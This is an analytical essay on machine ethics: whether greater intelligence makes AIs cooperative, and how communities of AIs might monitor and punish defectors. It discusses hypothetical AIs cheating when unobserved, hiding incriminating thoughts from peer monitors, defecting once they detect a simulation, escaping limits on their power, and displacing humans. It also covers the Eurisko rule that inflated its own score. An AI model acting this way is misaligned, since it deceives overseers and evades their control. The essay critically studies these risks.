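This is good advice for an agent surrounded by cheats, since cooperators do best when they find one another. But it sets a standard only relative to an AI's neighbours, so if they cheat nine times out of ten, the AI could follow the advice by cheating eight times. A population can also move down the ladder, since programs like TESTER can spread once its members become too forgiving.

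### How AIs might do better than humans

Hall's book contains a long list of "good news". Much of it is about what designers could do or what AIs might do, and he did not claim that all of it would happen automatically.

One item on the list concerns childhood. Genes can't predict what kind of society a child will enter, so in Hall's view they prepare it for the worst, and children have to learn consideration for others. Designers could reverse this by making AIs that start out nice and learn selfishness and revenge only if they need to. A human also has to learn from scratch what earlier generations knew, whereas a new AI could copy much of what other AIs had learned and might start with memories from many predecessors. Hall regarded morality as a summary of lessons that earlier generations learned the hard way. He concluded that an AI with access to the lessons themselves would have less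 need of a conscience to overrule its common sense. This is plausible where a conscience makes up for ignorance, as in the village with its fields, but inherited experience does not help where an agent already knows exactly what it would gain by cheating.

The argument from long lifetimes is stronger. An AI need not die of old age, so it has more reason to care about distant consequences, and others have more time to discover what it did. In game-theoretic terms, a longer future can raise the discount factor, δ. But δ also depends on how long a particular relationship will last. An AI that expects to exist for a thousand years may still cheat a partner it expects to deal with only once, unless other partners will hear about it.

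Hall expected AIs to learn of one another's conduct, because they could track far more individuals than humans can, and in more detail. This would raise *q*, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. Indirect reciprocity works when *q* is greater than *c*/*b*, so agents that know one another's reputations 95% of the time can sustain favours that cost the giver up to 95% of what the receiver gains. At 50%, the limit falls to half. This may be the best item on Hall's list, although easy copying could work against it, since a cheat might escape a bad reputation by returning as an apparently new AI.

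Hall also hoped that AIs would lack the human tendency to obey authority against conscience. In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that ordinary people would inflict what they believed was severe pain on a stranger because a scientist told them to. Hall traced this obedience to the pecking order, which let some members of a group survive a famine without a fight over who would go hungry. He thought markets now distribute resources better. But the armies and companies he expected to build AIs would want obedient ones. An AI that feels no deference is also harder to correct when its judgment is wrong.

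Finally, AIs might deceive themselves less than people do. People lie most convincingly when they believe the lie, so Hall thought evolution had made them good at believing their own lies. He hoped that AIs would understand their own motives better and therefore be more honest. He inferred from an experiment at Newcastle University that a crude cue switches human honesty on and off. Members of a department there paid for coffee by leaving money in a box. The price sheet had a picture of flowers in some weeks and a picture of someone's eyes in others, and the department collected nearly three times as much money in the weeks with the eyes.

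An AI might not need the cue, but the experiment also suggests that an AI might be less honest than a person when nobody is watching. If honesty evolved because other people might be watching, people are honest partly because they are easily fooled into feeling watched. A machine that knew exactly when nobody was watching would not make that mistake.

### Hall's two items of bad news

Hall recognised two differences between AIs and humans that could undermine his argument. One, which he called "inhomogeneity", is that the abilities of AIs may differ much more than those of humans, and the differences may depend more on which AI gets an early edge in acquiring resources. He wrote that this "could negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism". Hibbard had raised a similar worry about machines and humans two years earlier.

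The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why Hall was right to worry. Suppose you cheat a tit-for-tat player and then keep defecting. You get 5 points in the first round and *p* points in every later round, where *p* is what you can get without your partner's cooperation. Cooperating gives you 3 points in every round, so it is at least as good as cheating when δ ≥ 2/(5 − *p*). With the usual payoffs, *p* is 1 and the threshold is 1/2. The threshold rises to 0.8 if you have enough resources to get 2.5 points alone, and to about 0.95 if you can get 2.9. Once you can get 3, no δ below 1 is high enough. A long lifetime will therefore not make an agent cooperate once it no longer needs its partners, even if it can't conquer them.

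Hall also expected AIs to be self-interested. He thought companies would build aggressive, selfish AIs, and armies would build AIs with equally disturbing motives. He also argued that any goal produces a kind of self-interest. If two agents with different goals could both use the same resource, each will prefer to have it. This is true even if their designers wanted both to pursue the good of humanity, since the two may understand that good differently.

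In the Terasem lecture, he added that evolution would make the problem worse. At first, engineers copy the designs that work best. Once AIs help design their successors, an AI that promotes its own ideas will have more influence on the next generation than one that doesn't, so self-interest will spread.

Hall listed self-interest both as bad news and as one of the invariants he wanted designers to build in. These views may be consistent, because self-interest can make an agent behave well when others can punish it. They can do that as long as no agent is much stronger than the rest. But if abilities become very unequal, the same self-interest gives the strongest agent a reason to take what it wants. Hall's replies were that AIs would take about a decade to become much more capable than humans, which would limit anyone's early advantage, and that unequal agents could still gain from trade.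 He did not explain what would keep a strong AI honest once it could gain more by taking than by trading.

### Does the human evidence support him?

To support his claim that intelligence makes agents better behaved, Hall said that criminality and IQ have a strong negative correlation in humans, though his chapter cites no study for this. He also said that most career criminals are poor, so poverty may explain part of the pattern. People with high IQs usually have better ways to make money, and they may be harder to catch. Most importantly, most people already have a conscience, so a correlation among them is weak evidence about how a highly intelligent agent built without one would behave. Hall himself assumed that intelligence alone is not enough to make an agent behave well when he warned about superhuman psychopaths.

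His economic evidence came from a 2006 World Bank survey of national wealth. In high-income countries, average wealth per person was $439,063, of which $353,339 (about 80%) was "intangible capital", which includes education and reliable institutions. In low-income countries, the average was $7,532, of which $4,434 (59%) was intangible. Hall concluded that cheating is advantageous only in the very short term. The figures suggest that societies benefit from honesty and the rule of law, although wealth also helps a country pay for schools and courts. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a group already does better when its members cooperate. Hall needed to show that cooperating is also better for each member, and a thief may find more to steal in a rich, trusting country than in a poor one.

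Moral progress is better evidence for Hall's view. He wrote that 40,000 years ago, people lived in tribes of a few hundred that were more or less constantly at war, while today whole continents live largely at peace. Human genes have hardly changed in that time, so he credited better ideas for the change. He expected designers to build AIs entirely out of human ideas, and they could select the best ones.

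Greater intelligence may not have caused the improvement, however. If human brains have stayed much the same, people became "smarter" only by accumulating knowledge and institutions. In 2000 Hall himself called ethical progress over the previous four decades modest, and he called the twentieth century, which produced so much science, the "Genocide Century". He blamed its worst governments on individual rulers with too much power and thought the liberal democracies did less evil because rules constrained them. This suggests that limits on power may have done more than intelligence to improve human behaviour, and a very capable AI could escape such limits.

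### Peter Voss's critique

The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who chaired the Foresight Institute, strongly recommended Hall's 2000 paper in the institute's short notice, *"Ethics for Machines" paper*. Peter Voss, who like Hall was a senior associate of the institute, disagreed. In the institute's *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, he accused Hall of using vague and shifting definitions, condemning self-interest and common sense, and denying that morality can be derived by reason. He also thought Hall had overlooked the importance of high-level intelligence and consciousness.

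Hall argued that philosophers who derive morality from first principles have to choose their axioms, and that even a principle like Kant's, which tells people to act only on rules they could will everyone to follow, leaves too much open. Someone could propose as a universal law that everybody must put the needs of redheaded white males first. Hall still saw some use for reasoning, since he thought computer simulations might help people compare moral codes, but he trusted rules that had survived a long history more than recently devised ones.

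Hall also partly answered the point about self-interest when he wrote that moral codes work against people's *perceived* self-interest, which leaves room for obedience to serve their real interests in the end. By 2007 he thought self-interest could help keep AIs honest. He had also moved closer to Voss on intelligence, now arguing that humans had become better mostly by becoming smarter. They remained further apart on consciousness. Hall thought people should treat a machine that acts conscious as if it were conscious, and his theory of moral codes did not depend on settling whether it was.

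Voss's most serious charge was that Hall confused description with prescription. A theory of how moral codes spread is not enough to show which codes are good. Hall tried to connect the two by equating the general good with the "fitness or dynamism" of a society. Voss objected that Hall had neither clearly defined this goal nor justified it, and Hall's paper has no good answer. Hall suggests, for example, that it is probably moral for corporations to exist, because Western societies have been more dynamic since they appeared. But he also counts military power among the things that help a code spread. By that standard, a code that makes a society better at conquering its neighbours can be good, and a society of AIs might meet the same standard by displacing humans.

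## Does greater intelligence lead to greater cooperation?

Hall believed that people became morally better because they became smarter, but he still wanted designers to give machines a conscience. Mark Waser relied more on intelligence itself, and Goertzel and Pitt read him as claiming that Friendly AI is essentially inevitable. In 2010 Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied that even a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, might not be benevolent.

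### From having goals to needing help

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that nearly any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources, and that AIs would probably do so "like human sociopaths" unless they had explicit goals to the contrary. Waser responded in his 2008 paper, offering humans as a counterexample. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), he recalled replying that an agent that ignores everyone else's interests usually gets away with it only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches", and that an agent with enough foresight is bound to realise this.

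Waser, who did not define ethics by a list of duties, later adopted the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that the function of morality is to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible. Goertzel thought the 2008 paper's definition was imprecise, so he supplied his own in *Ethics as an Attractor*. He defined an ethics as a code that an agent is free to adopt or reject, and that leads it to do things for others that it believes it would not do without the code. The two definitions give different results for an AI that helps its neighbours only because it has calculated that it will benefit. Such an AI fits Haidt's definition as long as it cooperates, but not Goertzel's, because it would do the same things without any code.

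*Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Waser's argument that an agent would choose to be ethical to achieve its own goals, whatever they are. Help makes almost any goal easier to reach and interference makes it harder, so the agent has reason to care how others will respond. Those others have goals too, and it is rational for them to punish unethical behavior, even if only by withholding help. The agent therefore decides to be ethical to "obtain assistance, prevent interference, and most effectively achieve my goals". An agent with many goals has more reason to do this than one with a single short task, which it might finish before anyone reacts.

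The same post says agents should not be selfish, short-sighted or "over-optimize", and should promote everyone's goals equally, including their own. But its argument only gives an agent a reason to help those who can help or hinder it, and only as much as it takes to keep them cooperating. The argument also relies on what Waser called the agent's "obligatorily gregarious nature". Humans have such a nature because a person can hardly survive alone, but an AI that can copy itself and run its own factories might not have one.

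A commenter on the post thought the rules were much too confused to program into an AI, and that an AI might be dangerous because it took too long a view. The second objection is a problem for an argument that relies on foresight, because an AI that can foresee retaliation can also foresee a time when retaliation won't matter.

By 2014 Waser had proposed a way to make the rules more precise. Some things help with nearly any goal, including survival, self-improvement, efficiency and community, and he suggested scoring an action by its effect on other individuals' access to them. A programmer could then compare two actions without first settling what everybody ultimately wants. But a total score requires weights, and people who agree that both efficiency and survival matter may disagree about how much efficiency would justify one death. Waser saw his method's ability to represent the moralities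 of different political groups as an advantage, though if it can represent all of them, it gives no basis for choosing among them.

### Three routes to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways intelligence might lead an AI to treat humans well. The AI might find good behaviour useful, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They thought each was either insufficient or unlikely to happen without deliberate design.

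Waser's argument relied on good behaviour being useful. Fox (2012), in *Benevolence*, an article for LessWrong's wiki, wrote that people cooperate partly to have favours returned, to gain a good reputation and to avoid punishment. He thought such reasons would lead an AI to be benevolent only while humans were roughly as powerful as it was, because a much more intelligent AI would not care about any reward or punishment humans could deliver.

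The argument doesn't require equal power. A beekeeper looks after bees for their honey, though they are not her equals. Weaker parties can be fairly safe as long as they provide something that the stronger party can't get more easily elsewhere. But they have little say in how they live, and the arrangement can end. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) reports that Fox used horses as an example in a talk on the subject. People fed and sheltered huge numbers of working horses while they needed them for transport, and kept far fewer once they had engines.

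An AI might also gain more by being benevolent than by merely acting benevolent. Fox noted that people sometimes cooperate to show that they are truly altruistic, as far as they can make their motives visible. If humans could read an AI's motives and refused to deal with AIs that didn't care about them, even an indifferent AI might have reason to change. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips. It can make 1,000 alone or 5,000 with human help, and humans will help only if it really cares about them. If caring reduces its output by a fifth, it still makes 4,000, so it should make itself care.

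Fox objected that changing one's goals generally makes one less likely to achieve them, which is why Gandhi would refuse the pill. The paperclip example is an exception, but it works only if humans can tell real benevolence from an imitation and the AI can't reverse the change once it has their help. It also depends on the AI's capability, since an AI that could make 4,500 paperclips alone would end up with 500 fewer if it changed. The best time for an AI to become sincerely benevolent is therefore while it is still weak, and afterwards its resistance to changing its goals would help keep it benevolent. But designers would first need a reliable way to inspect its motives.

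It is harder to see how reasoning alone could lead an AI to value human welfare. Fox compared this to a moral shift described by Immanuel Kant, in which people come to value benevolence for its own sake. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the philosopher's 2010 article, connects the question to an older dispute. More rational machines should have better values if Kant was right about reason and values, but they need not if David Hume was right that reason does not determine what to want.

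Fox thought a powerful AI was unlikely to go through Kant's shift, because it would have reason to protect the goals it already had. He also argued in his talk that most goals an AI could have are incompatible with human survival. An AI with a simple goal might consume things that humans value, and one with a complex goal might arrange matter in a vast number of ways, very few of which would allow humans to survive. This is a good argument against expecting an AI to be benevolent by luck, but it doesn't show that designers who aim for benevolence will fail, and Fox concluded that they should try.

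### Waser's answers

Waser had already encountered one version of the objection about unequal power in 2008, when Goertzel suggested that a much more capable group would exploit a weaker one. Waser gave slavery as a counterexample. He thought it had ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation in the long run, not because the slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves had never been much less capable than their owners, so the case did not test his claim. Waser's account of the history is also doubtful, because the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman concluded that American slavery was still profitable shortly before the Civil War. Ending slavery may not make slave owners richer, even if it would make their society as a whole richer.

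In *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence* (2011), his reply to Fox and Shulman, Waser changed the claim to one about wisdom. He agreed that if intelligence means only skill at reaching goals, it does not imply benevolence, because somebody could give a very intelligent machine an evil goal. Wisdom, as he used the word, includes choosing the right goal, which he took to be fulfilling as many goals as possible. He argued that a wise agent would become more benevolent as it became more intelligent.

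Waser's argument faces a difficulty over whose goals a wise agent counts. If it counts everyone's, Waser has defined wisdom to include benevolence, and he still has to show that an intelligent AI will be wise. If it counts only its own, it will be benevolent only while it needs help, so the objection about power applies again.

*Rational Universal Benevolence*, from the same year, criticised Friendly AI for dividing the world into "us" and "them" and for rejecting the value of diversity. By 2014 diversity was Waser's main answer to what happens when nobody can threaten an AI. Citing *The Difference*, Scott Page's book on how diversity improves groups, he claimed that many diverse agents do better than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually become a stronger drive than sociopathy. This gives a strong AI a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on fear, and supports the premise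 that cooperators do better than defectors. It doesn't show that a strong AI needs humans, because an AI that wanted diverse viewpoints could build diverse AIs, and would need humans only if they contributed something those AIs could not.

Waser also conceded that a poorly designed AI "could easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem". He now held that humans behave well because of their moral sense, and that their rationality often gives them reasons not to. He therefore wanted to give AIs moral emotions, like human guilt and shame, that they could not modify and that would overrule their calculations. One of these emotions would make an AI want to have equals.

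Yudkowsky used Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote to discover useful rules of thumb, to show the danger of letting an AI rewrite all of itself. Eurisko gave each rule a score, and one rule quickly reached 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat found that this rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards, so Lenat moved a small part of the code out of their reach. Yudkowsky doubted that sealing off an AI's goals would work in the long term and relied on its top goal of Friendliness instead. The two disagreed about how to design a safe AI, but neither expected intelligence to make the design unnecessary.

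### Could a superintelligence last without benevolence?

Cannon agreed with Fox that engineers should not wait for benevolence to emerge, but he doubted that a superintelligence without it could last. One of his reasons was that some goals are self-defeating. He asked whether an AI could succeed at winning chess or curing cancer if it destroyed the context in which anyone could pursue those goals. A chess-playing AI needs an opponent, but the opponent could be another machine. An AI whose goal is zero cancer cases could achieve it by killing everyone.

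Cannon also thought a superintelligence would be flexible enough to adjust its goals, since people and even existing programs have competing goals and change their behaviour depending on the context. But a chess program that abandons an attack when the position changes still has the goal of winning. It plays better because it can change its plans, and it would not play any better if it could also change that goal.

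His argument from selection is harder to dismiss. He suspected that a civilisation could not survive long enough to gain such powers without becoming more benevolent, and that a superintelligence would have to respond to the same evolutionary pressures that had made humans more benevolent. This might well be true over a long enough period. But selection requires some competitors to fail, and if a hostile AI failed only after ten thousand years, its failure would come too late to help the people it had displaced. An AI with no serious rivals might also face little selection.

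Cannon countered the example of horses by pointing to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. Animals can seldom repay the people who protect them, but *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025) suggests that people sometimes protect animals to show others that they are generally cooperative. These signals have become more important as people have left small towns and dealt with more strangers. Growing wealth has also reduced the need to use animals as cheap resources. AIs might likewise treat humans well to show other AIs that they can be trusted.

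This is the most promising way of extending reciprocity to outsiders, but it would protect them unevenly. The post notes that kindness to dogs is a better signal than kindness to octopuses, partly because dogs can show gratitude and people can fairly easily notice how they are treated. Many people who are kind to dogs also eat pigs, so the protection humans received would depend on whether AIs treated them as people treat dogs or as people treat pigs.

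### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the critics' view in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could in principle have nearly any final goal. Intelligence here means skill in finding ways to reach goals, and a final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, called this skill "optimization power". They thought people expect intelligent machines to be honest or modest because they like intelligence and therefore associate it with other good qualities. But an AI that is very good at making paperclips need not be honest or ever decide that it has made enough. Muehlhauser and Helm also dismissed Hall's evidence about crime and IQ, because machine intelligence has little to do with IQ.

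The thesis conflicts with Waser's original argument less than it seems to, because Waser's agent can keep whatever final goal it has. An AI that wants only paperclips may trade honestly with its neighbours for as long as honest trade brings in more wire. Whether honest trade does so depends on how many neighbours the AI has and what they can do. Muehlhauser and Helm discussed only a single AI, for simplicity, and acknowledged that several competing AIs might be even less predictable. Their argument therefore leaves open the possibility that an AI will be benevolent for instrumental reasons. It is a much greater problem for the hope that an AI will come to value human welfare just by becoming more intelligent.

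The thesis is also about what is possible, so it doesn't determine what is likely. *Balancing safety and waste* points out that AIs might still turn out moral more often than not, and gives humans as an example of minds that became moral "by default". The example may be unrepresentative, since a species that had never developed morality would not be discussing the question. The post calls relying on a correlation between intelligence and morality a terrible plan.

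In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung argues that a superintelligence that already had harmful final goals would usually keep them, however good it was at moral judgement. He also rejects an objection based on the views that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who judges an act wrong is thereby motivated to avoid it. If both views were true, a superintelligence that discovered the moral facts would have some motivation to obey them. Dung gives tentative reasons to think that the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence built with methods close to today's, especially reinforcement learning.

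### Recent claims of convergence

Some writers still argue that greater intelligence leads to cooperation. *Message to Any Future AI* lists benevolence as a possible subgoal for most types of advanced AI, much as Waser did. *Solace* claims that brighter minds tend to be more compassionate, citing exceptionally gifted children and the apparent concern for human wellbeing in large language models. But these models learn from human writing and their developers train them to be helpful, so their good behaviour may come from training rather than intelligence.

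*A critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* makes a distinction like Waser's between intelligence and wisdom. It argues that an AI can improve itself repeatedly only if it can evaluate possible changes and absorb them, and that an AI able to do both would have "superwisdom", which includes self-awareness. An AI that rewrites itself does need to tell good changes from bad ones, but a paperclip-making AI could judge each change by how many paperclips it would add, and it could have excellent judgement without being moral.

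Others have attacked Bostrom's separate claim that some goals that an AI would find useful for almost any purpose, such as hoarding resources, would threaten humans. *Down with the Old orthogonality thesis, up with the New* announces empirical research that it says falsifies this claim. Experiments could show that hoarding fails in particular environments, but they could not refute the general claim, because that would require showing that no useful goal is harmful in any environment a superintelligence might face.

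Even true benevolence might not be good for humans. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), Pearce imagines a superintelligence with a godlike ability to take the perspective of others. He doesn't expect it to favour humans in particular, and he finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living in their present form. Cannon likewise warns against confusing general benevolence with the survival of humanity.

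In *Ethical Attractors*, Jariwala (2025) tries to support the convergence claim mathematically. The paper studies potential games, in which a single quantity, the potential, rises whenever one player gains by changing its own move. Jariwala offers a proof that agents following common rules, such as copying the majority or learning by trial and error, tend to increase the potential until they settle into cooperation.

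Climbing the potential doesn't always lead to cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, is also a potential game. If the potential is 0 when both players cooperate, it rises to 2 when one switches to defecting, because that player gets 5 points instead of 3. It rises to 3, its highest value, when the other defects too and gets 1 point instead of 0. Players who climb the potential therefore end up in mutual defection. They will settle on cooperation only if something such as repeated play or punishment has already changed the payoffs.

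## How would a community of AIs keep its members in line?

In a repeated game between two players, a player who is cheated can punish the other by defecting in return. This works less well in a group. Suppose ten AIs share a power supply that fails if they overload it, and one of them takes more than its share. If the other nine retaliate by taking more too, they will all lose power. A group therefore needs punishments that hurt only the offender, and members who are willing to carry them out.

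### Omohundro's social contracts

Some of the social contracts in Omohundro's 2009 talk hardly need enforcing. Once everybody else drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left. Such a rule is hard to change because everyone has to switch together, as Sweden's drivers did in September 1967. Rules against overfishing or pollution are harder to maintain, since each member gains by breaking them while the others comply.

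Omohundro wrote that rules of this second kind would require the AIs to monitor one another and groups of them to enforce the contract. They would also have to limit the power of any individual, prevent certain kinds of collusion, check on the AIs doing the monitoring, and punish members who failed to punish others.

These requirements clearly depend on one another, though his slides don't explain how they fit together. If ten AIs are equally powerful, nine can restrain the tenth, so limiting each AI's power keeps the group stronger than any member. But if six of the ten act together, the other four can't restrain them, so limiting individual power is of little use without also limiting collusion. Omohundro also wanted monitors to learn only what the contract specified. Otherwise an AI could use what it learned about a neighbour to exploit that neighbour.

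He compared these arrangements with existing solutions. A body's immune system fights cancer, in which some cells multiply at the expense of the rest, and a society's police and courts deal with criminals. In 2011, Omohundro suggested that people could first build deliberately limited AIs, which would help design a global "immune system" against accidents and malicious machines.

The comparison with the immune system is too optimistic. A body's cells have nearly identical genes, and most have no descendants outside it, so an immune cell has little to gain by siding with a tumour. AIs with different goals are more like citizens, so the police are a better comparison. But the police are usually stronger than any one citizen, and societies have trouble controlling them too. Omohundro recognised a similar problem at the design stage, because he thought people would need AIs to help design these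 systems and would have to trust them.

Contracts also restrain only agents that have something to lose. Omohundro later divided badly behaved AIs into six classes: poorly designed, simplistic, greedy, destructive, murderous and sadistic. A greedy AI may keep a contract because it wants the benefits of trade. He thought the more destructive kinds would be particularly hard to negotiate with, because they want little except survival and destruction. A community would have to stop such AIs by force or prevent anyone from building them.

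### A community with shared ethics

Building on Omohundro's talk, Goertzel and Pitt pictured AGIs with roughly similar ethics, which would make it easier for the AGIs to agree on what counts as misconduct. The two thought AGIs would be better at noticing misconduct if they could read one another's minds. An AI can behave perfectly while planning something harmful, but a peer that can inspect its plans may be able to intervene before it acts.

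Goertzel and Pitt therefore favoured AIs that store much of their knowledge explicitly. Their ideal in this respect was Cyc, which represents knowledge as logical statements in a standard vocabulary, so one copy could follow another's reasoning fairly easily. But most AGI researchers doubted that such a system could become an advanced AGI with a feasible amount of computing power. Goertzel and Pitt's own system, OpenCog, combined logical statements with a representation closer to a neural network, which is harder to read.

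Even two copies of OpenCog could come to have trouble understanding each other, because each would form new concepts from its own experience. An AI that manages a port might have a concept for a certain pattern of delays that an AI that treats patients lacks. Goertzel and Pitt proposed a mechanism called Psynese to translate one AI's thoughts into the mental language of another, but nobody had implemented it yet. It would also need protection from tampering by the AI being translated, which could otherwise leave out incriminating thoughts.

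Goertzel and Pitt pointed to two existing networks that discourage cheating without a central authority. BitTorrent is a file-sharing network in which many programs follow a common protocol, with guards against "leechers" that download files without contributing. Bitcoin uses cryptography to secure payments without a central bank. Both depend on most participants following the original design, and one participant in a large network is very unlikely to gain control of enough others to subvert the network.

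These networks show that decentralised enforcement can work, but their rules are unusually easy to check. A BitTorrent program can count the data it receives, and anyone can verify the signature on a Bitcoin payment. There is no comparable test for whether an AI's ethics have changed. Relying on the majority also assumes that most members won't fail at the same time and that one member can't create a majority by copying itself. Bitcoin deals with the copying problem by making influence depend on computing power instead of the number of accounts. A community of AIs that did the same would give the most influence to its most powerful members, which are the ones it most needs to restrain.

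### Who does the punishing?

Punishing an offender usually requires some sacrifice from the punisher, while the whole group benefits. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that members who cooperate but never punish can therefore exploit those who do.

Suppose one of ten AIs can gain 4 points by cheating. Each of the other nine can fine it 1 point, but loses half a point by doing so. If all nine fine the cheat, it loses 9 points and ends up 5 points worse off. But each of the nine would save half a point by leaving the job to the other eight. If six of them hold back, the fines come to only 3 points, and the cheat ends up 1 point better off.

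Omohundro's answer was to punish those who fail to punish. An AI that saves half a point by doing nothing might then lose several points in fines. But whoever imposes these fines also loses points by doing so, and will be tempted to leave it to others. Adding more levels of punishment only moves the problem to the next level. Henrich and Boyd thought the temptation would get weaker at each level, because when few members cheat, there are even fewer occasions to punish someone for not punishing. A slight tendency to copy the majority might then be enough to keep the system going.

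Groups can also make punishment less of a burden on the members who carry it out. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which members first signal that they are willing to punish, then do so only if enough others join them. Bowles and Gintis consider ostracism in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*. Members may lose little by refusing to deal with a cheat if they have other partners, but ostracism is a weak threat against an AI that doesn't need partners.

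*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) explains how people could have evolved to punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Cooperating takes the same sacrifice however many cheats there are, while punishing takes less as cheats become rarer. Competition between groups can therefore preserve punishers more easily than cooperators who don't punish. This process needs many groups, some of which do worse than others, so it would be of little use to people who want the first community of AIs to work. Designers could instead make every member willing to punish, as long as members don't later remove that willingness to avoid the sacrifice.

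The solution to the free-rider problem can also sustain rules that do no good. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that a strategy of obeying a rule, punishing those who break it and punishing those who fail to punish can be stable if the punishments are severe enough.

Suppose our ten AIs have a rule that each must waste 1 point's worth of energy every day. An AI that refuses saves 1 point but loses 9 in fines. The others also fine any AI that wastes its energy but won't fine those that refuse. All ten would be better off without the rule, but none gains by being the first to ignore it.

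Omohundro noted that some social contracts go against the preferences of every member. The members can escape such a contract by changing the rule together, and he wanted contracts to include formal procedures for this. Without such a procedure, reformers would have to agree privately to stop enforcing the rule, and the community might treat this as the collusion it is supposed to prevent. Effective punishment makes bad norms harder to remove, which makes it more important to begin with good ones.

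### Showing the source code

Humans also use the methods described so far. AIs may have another option, because they are programs and can show one another their source code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how this could produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Each player writes a program and submits it to a shared computer, which lets every program read the others before they choose their moves. Suppose you submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program has exactly the same text as yours, and otherwise defects. Call it Match. With the usual payoffs, your score depends on the two programs as follows:

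| Your program | Against Match | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always Defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If the other player submits Match, you get 3 points by submitting it too. Any other program makes Match defect, which leaves you with at most 1 point. So neither player can gain by switching to another program. Tennenholtz called a set of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

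The players cooperate even though they will never meet again, so their cooperation doesn't depend on how much they care about the future. Match also does better than tit-for-tat when cooperation is rare. Tit-for-tat loses a point the first time it meets a permanent defector, but Match loses nothing because it can recognise the defector before the game begins.

Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. Each player submits the same program, which contains instructions for every player's part and for punishing anyone whose program is different. If an AI tries to free-ride by deleting the instructions to punish, its text no longer matches, so the others punish it even if it would never have cheated. But the proof covers only one deviating player at a time, so it doesn't rule out two AIs gaining by changing their programs together. The programs can also enforce unfair terms, as in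 the folk theorem for repeated games.

Match is also fragile. If the two programs differ by a single space, both players defect. Match even defects against a program that always cooperates, as the table shows. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which identical programs would be impractical. AIs manage two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give. Both funds value fighting global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000 units of value. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If only one fights global warming, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the AIs may need different code because they serve different causes.

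Some programs can cooperate without being identical. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other player will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, allows both programs to find the proof they need even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simpler program, which cooperates immediately 1% of the time and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies the result. Two such programs would simulate each other forever if not for the 1% chance, which means that one of the simulations eventually cooperates and all the others copy that choice. A player who always defects against this program gets 1.04 points on average, compared with the 3 points available from cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer,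 in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, regard simulation-based programs as relatively robust. However, a sophisticated AI might be able to tell when another AI is simulating it, and could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

### Changing goals to win trust

Hall had a similar hope for what he called "Open Source" honesty. In his Terasem lecture, he predicted that AIs that could guarantee their trustworthiness would quickly form cooperating communities, without the mutual distrust that humans have. But disclosure helps only if the other AIs approve of what it reveals, and proof that an AI wants only paperclips would not reassure them.

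Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that such an AI might change its goals to be trusted. It would do so if it expected the change to serve its current goals, if it cared how others treated it, and if they could at least partly observe its goals. This generalizes the earlier case of a paperclip AI that made itself care about humans to get their help.

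In one of their examples, an AI wants Alice's help and promises her a reward. Once she has helped, the AI has no reason to give it to her. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't help. If the AI visibly changes its goals so that it hates breaking promises, Alice can trust it. The AI then has to give her the reward, but even by its original goals it is better off than it would have been without her help.

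AIs could form alliances in the same way. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks, both might change their goals to value the two equally, because each expects cooperation to produce more of what it originally wanted. A community of AIs might come to share values this way even if their designers hadn't given them the same ethics.

The ability to change goals also creates new reasons for distrust. An AI that breaks its word could then change its goals to persuade new partners that it is now honest. This gives it less to lose by ruining its reputation, so its reputation is weaker evidence that it will keep its word. Partners also have to worry about later changes to each other's goals. Suppose the two allies meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They might agree, because by their new, mixed goals the extra thumbtacks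 could make up for having no paperclips. The paperclip AI could guard against this by refusing any later change that would be bad for paperclips, but the thumbtack AI would then have less reason to trust it.

Competition could push the process much further. Miller and colleagues imagine AIs that have barely enough resources to survive and get more if they put more weight on being good allies. Each would have to give up more of its original goals to keep up with the rest. The AIs might end up cooperating very well with one another but caring little about what their designers wanted, including human welfare. They could avoid this by agreeing on a limit, but any AI that secretly broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

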